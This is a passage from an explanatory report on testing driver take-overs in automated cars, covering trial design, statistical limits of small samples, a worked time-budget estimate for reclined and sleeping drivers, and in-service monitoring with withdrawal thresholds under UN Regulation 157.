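If the driver's response is only a convenience, the outcome in the bottom row has to be acceptable. A car that usually reaches a shoulder or a rest area might meet that standard, but one that usually stops in its lane needs drivers who respond nearly every time. Letting those drivers sleep would remove most of the protection they provide.

Under Regulation 157, the defenders are largely right about stationary cars and planned exits, because the car must handle both even if nobody responds. Their case is weaker for severe failures and for stops in live lanes, which the regulation permits when the car cannot reach a better place. A carmaker that calls the driver's response a convenience should be able to show where its car would stop on each part of the route if the driver were asleep, and whether it could still get there after its main computer or a power supply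 failed.

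## Testing a design and judging the evidence for it

A carmaker that wants to let drivers rest has to show either that they can take over in time and then drive well, or that the car stays safe if they don't. Published experiments answer part of this question for particular seats, drivers and simulated roads. But a new car model combines a seat, an alarm, a monitoring system and a way of stopping, and nobody has tested that combination.

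### Planning the test

The test depends on the driver's role. At Level 2, the trial should present a failure with no warning and count how many drivers catch it. At Level 3, it should test the response to a take-over request. At Level 4, it should test the planned hand-over before the exit, and whether the car can park itself if the occupant does not wake up.

The tester then chooses the worst driver state the car permits, even if the manual forbids it. A Level 3 manual may forbid sleep, but under Regulation 157 a car can take 45 seconds after the last sign of an awake driver to issue a takeover request, and some drivers will be asleep by then. The trial should therefore include people who have just dozed off, with the seat as far back as its lock allows. If nothing stops drivers from crossing their legs or holding a laptop, some participants should do that too.

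The time budget should be based on how far ahead the car can recognize a problem, given the road and the car's sensors. A carmaker that measures its volunteers' response times first may be tempted to choose a budget they happened to meet. Before the trial, the carmaker should also decide what share of drivers must succeed and which errors count as failures. It should count drivers who never respond as failures rather than treat them as missing data.

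Measuring the quality of a take-over is harder than timing it, because the measures can conflict. A driver who brakes abruptly scores well on distance from the obstacle but badly on how hard they brake. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of take-over quality in the literature but no accepted criterion. Wörle and colleagues had trained observers watch video of the take-over and combine lane keeping, speed control, signalling and other behaviour into one score. This score depends on judgement, so the observers should not know which drivers had slept.

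### How a trial can mislead

A simulator is the safest place to test how a sleepy driver responds to a crashed car, but because nobody can get hurt, people may fall asleep sooner and respond less urgently. A test track feels more real but limits what researchers can try. Makris and Osvalder (2022), in *Experimental Setup for Assessing Drivers’ Experiences of Reclined Sitting Posture*, describe a track trial with a top speed of 30 km/h, a safety operator with a brake pedal in the front passenger seat and a test leader in the back. They warn that the operator may make drivers feel observed. At that speed, each 1,000-metre straight takes two minutes, so few people would fall asleep. The set-up is better suited to studying comfort, its intended purpose, than to studying take-overs after sleep.

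Researchers could have the same people do an easy take-over in a simulator and in a real car. If the times and errors match, researchers can put more trust in the simulator's results for dangerous situations. According to UN News (2026), the UN rules adopted in June require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet strict credibility criteria.

Trials also differ in whether participants fall asleep on their own or are asked to sleep. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, report that half the participants in a simulator study of a Level 3 system slept during it. Spontaneous sleep shows how often drivers might doze off, but researchers cannot control when it happens. Asking people to sleep produces more awakenings to study, but those people know that an alarm is coming. Participants also do not always follow instructions. Tomzig and colleagues told theirs to sleep no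 more than four hours the night before, but they slept between 40 minutes and six and a half hours.

Without recordings of brain activity, researchers can mistake resting for sleeping. In 20 of Tomzig's 72 nap drives, for example, the person was already awake when the take-over request came. Counting those drives as awakenings would have made sleep look less harmful. The 16.4-second average take-over time seems to include them, so the average for people who were asleep may be longer.

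Practice makes study participants look better at taking over than owners will be. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), participants had a ten-minute practice drive, and each of their nine take-overs came within a minute of switching on the automation. An owner may be out of practice and have been reading for an hour. Researchers need some practice runs so that they don't measure confusion about the simulator, but they can limit the distortion by reporting each person's first take-over after practice separately, or by testing people again months later.

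A test on an empty, straight road, like Tomzig's, can show whether people can wake up and press a button, but not whether they can find a gap in traffic. In an experiment cited in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. In the 2025 experiment, all drivers had 7 seconds to take over, and they braked harder and came closer to a collision as traffic got heavier.

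Participants are usually healthier, more sober and more willing than the public, partly by design. *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* (Weitzel, 2013) leaves out drowsiness, drugs and alcohol because ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, assumed a driver in good condition. That assumption makes no sense for a cabin built for rest, which needs to be tested with older people, heavy sleepers, people with poor hearing and people coming off a night shift. Some of the worst cases, such as a drunk driver on a real road, would be unethical to test, so the car has to be safe without any help from those drivers.

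### Why averages and small trials reveal little about slow drivers

A time budget has to be long enough for slow drivers, and an average gives little information about them. The older drivers who had been reading had an average time of 4.33 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, about 42 per cent of them would be late with a budget of that length.

The log-normal distribution puts about one in 100 of these drivers above 10 seconds, but a symmetrical normal distribution with the same average and spread puts only one in 1,000 there. A trial with a few dozen people usually cannot show which distribution is right, because it includes hardly anyone from the tail. UDV's recommendation of 12 to 15 seconds for tired drivers has a similar limit, because it is based on what is enough for most of them, and a regulator also needs to know about the rest.

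Counting successes avoids guessing the shape of the distribution but takes many trials. If every driver has the same chance *p* of failing, the chance that *n* drivers all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. For the 31 woken drivers who all took over within 15 seconds, that rate is 9.2 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a shortcut for estimating this limit when an operation has not yet gone wrong in more than 30 cases, by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 31 drivers, the shortcut gives 9.7 per cent.

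| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For one class of hazard, an industry code that Weitzel cites accepts a test in which 20 drivers all cope, which shows only that about 85 per cent of drivers can. Road trials are rarely large enough to show much more. L3Pilot, the European project that led to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), had more than 750 people test 70 vehicles in seven countries. If 750 people each took over once and nobody failed, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 250.

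Good designs can fail these tests too. A car whose drivers fail only once in 10,000 requests is ten times better than the limit in the bottom row, but it would have about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 2,995 trials. The trials would also take a long time. Tomzig's sessions lasted 90 to 150 minutes, so 3,000 sessions at two an evening would occupy one simulator every night for more than four years.

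Repeating the test with the same people is cheaper but provides weaker evidence. Suppose 1 person in 100 sleeps through the alarm every time. A group of 100 volunteers has a 37 per cent chance of including no such person, no matter how many times each volunteer is tested. A carmaker that cannot afford to test 3,000 different people should not claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It can instead make the car's automatic stop safe enough that a higher rate is acceptable, or allow drivers less freedom at first and collect evidence as people use the car.

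### A worked assessment

Suppose a carmaker wants to know whether a driver may read upright, lie back awake or lie back asleep. The reclined seat is at 60 degrees and traffic is light. The time budget ends when the driver must be in control. The aim is to estimate how long a slow driver, roughly the slowest in ten, needs to take control.

The best figures for looking and deciding come from UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, in which 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over driving after a very distracting task. Ninety per cent looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds and switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds. Based on the longer times, a driver needs 4 seconds to look up and another 4 to get their hands and feet in place, decide and take control.

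The seat needs 10 seconds to rise, near the fast end of the 9 to 16 seconds calculated for the production seats that Yang measured. The 20 seconds for waking is a guess, because none of the take-over experiments timed waking separately from the rest of the take-over.

| Step | Upright reader | Reclined, awake | Reclined, asleep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake | 0 s | 0 s | 20 s |
| Rise | 0 s | 10 s | 10 s |
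| Look at the road | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Decide and take control | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total, one step at a time | 8 s | 18 s | 38 s |
| Total if the seat rises during the other steps | 8 s | 10 s | 28 s |
| With a 10-second budget | 2 s to spare | 0 to 8 s late | 18 to 28 s late |
| With a 60-second budget | 52 s to spare | 42 to 50 s to spare | 22 to 32 s to spare, but groggy |

A driver who is reading while seated upright can take over within a 10-second budget, but with only two seconds to spare. Heavy traffic could use up one of those seconds, and about one driver in ten takes longer than estimated. Reading is therefore defensible at Level 3 if the car can also stop safely when a driver does not take over in time.

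The 10 seconds must also end before the car reaches the obstacle, because the driver still needs time to brake or change lanes. In the 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues found the best results when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control. If the 10 seconds included that time, only 4 or 5 seconds would remain for the take-over, and the slow reader would fail. The 5 to 6 seconds are a rough guide, because every driver had the same 7 seconds and those with the most time left were the ones who had responded fastest. The experiment does not show that slower drivers would do as well if they had more time.

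Whether the awake, reclined driver passes depends on how much they can do while the seat is rising. At 60 degrees, the dashboard probably hides most of the road, so the true total is likely well above 10 seconds. At 40 degrees, the same seat would take about 4 seconds to rise, and the total would be between 8 and 12 seconds. Yang's drivers began steering or braking from 40 degrees before the seat was up, which suggests the total is closer to 8. A trial could settle this easily because nobody would have to fall asleep.

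The reclined sleeper misses the 10-second deadline under any plausible assumptions. Even if raising the seat took no time, the total would be 28 seconds. With a 60-second deadline, the sleeper reaches the controls in time unless waking takes more than about 42 seconds, or 52 if the seat rises while the person wakes. Some people may take that long. The slowest of the nine people whom Diederichs and colleagues tested without time pressure needed about three and a half minutes.

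Drivers who have been asleep keep their lane poorly for three to five minutes after taking back the controls. Allowing five minutes for this recovery, they need five to six minutes in total, including the time to reach the controls. A 60-second budget is therefore long enough to pass a test of take-over time but too short to pass one of take-over quality. At 130 km/h, even that budget requires 2.2 kilometres of notice.

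Adding the slow time for each step probably overstates the total, because the same person is rarely slow at everything. But these times only mark off the slowest tenth of drivers, so a carmaker that needs 99 drivers in 100 to succeed would have to use longer times for every step. It would have almost no data for estimating the longer waking time.

### What to record after release

A customer fleet can record take-overs much faster than a laboratory can. In Gershon and colleagues' study, Super Cruise handed steering back to the driver about once every 21 miles. At that rate, a fleet with a similar system would record 3,000 take-overs in 63,000 miles, which a thousand cars could cover within a week or two. To avoid using customers to discover basic faults, the carmaker should start with the most cautious version, perhaps allowing only upright reading, and permit more recline once the results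 support it.

Each record should include the driver's state before the request as well as the response to it. A proposed amendment to the new UN rules, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would set image recording at 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event. If the event were a take-over request, the recording would usually end before a sleeping driver had taken over, and it would not show when the driver's eyes had closed. A better record would log eye closure, seat angle, steering and braking once a second, from five minutes before the request to ten minutes after. This would require only 900 readings of each and no stored video of the driver's face.

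The carmaker also has to record hours of use, because the counts can't be converted into rates without them. Hours when the camera cannot see the driver's eyes should be counted separately. Counting them as hours awake would make the system look safer the more often the camera's view was blocked, for example by sunglasses.

The table applies to a Level 3 system that forbids sleep.

| What to record | Limit the feature if | Withdraw the feature if |
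| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests missed or answered late | A few drivers account for most of them | The rate is clearly above the one in the safety case |
| Eyes closed for more than 3 seconds | Owners do it more as they gain experience | Drivers sleep and the car carries on without a warning |
| Seat angle at each request | Drivers respond worse at larger angles | Drivers can reach untested angles and an update cannot prevent it |
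| Stops made by the car | Stops in live lanes cluster on certain roads | Such stops are more common than the safety case assumed, on most roads |

"Clearly above" needs a numerical threshold. If the safety case is based on drivers missing 1 request in 1,000, the carmaker should expect about 10 misses in 10,000 requests. If that rate is correct, the chance of 20 or more misses is less than 1 in 200, and so is the chance of five or more in the first 1,000 requests. Either result would justify suspending the feature while engineers look for the cause. A serious crash in which the car failed to detect that the driver was asleep would justify suspending it immediately, even if the miss rate was not yet known.

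The carmaker should agree these withdrawal limits with the approving authority before sales begin. Once customers have paid for a feature, the company has a reason to explain away bad results, and an authority that accepted a safety case without limits would have to argue about them after the first crash. The new UN rules leave room for such an agreement, since their drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.
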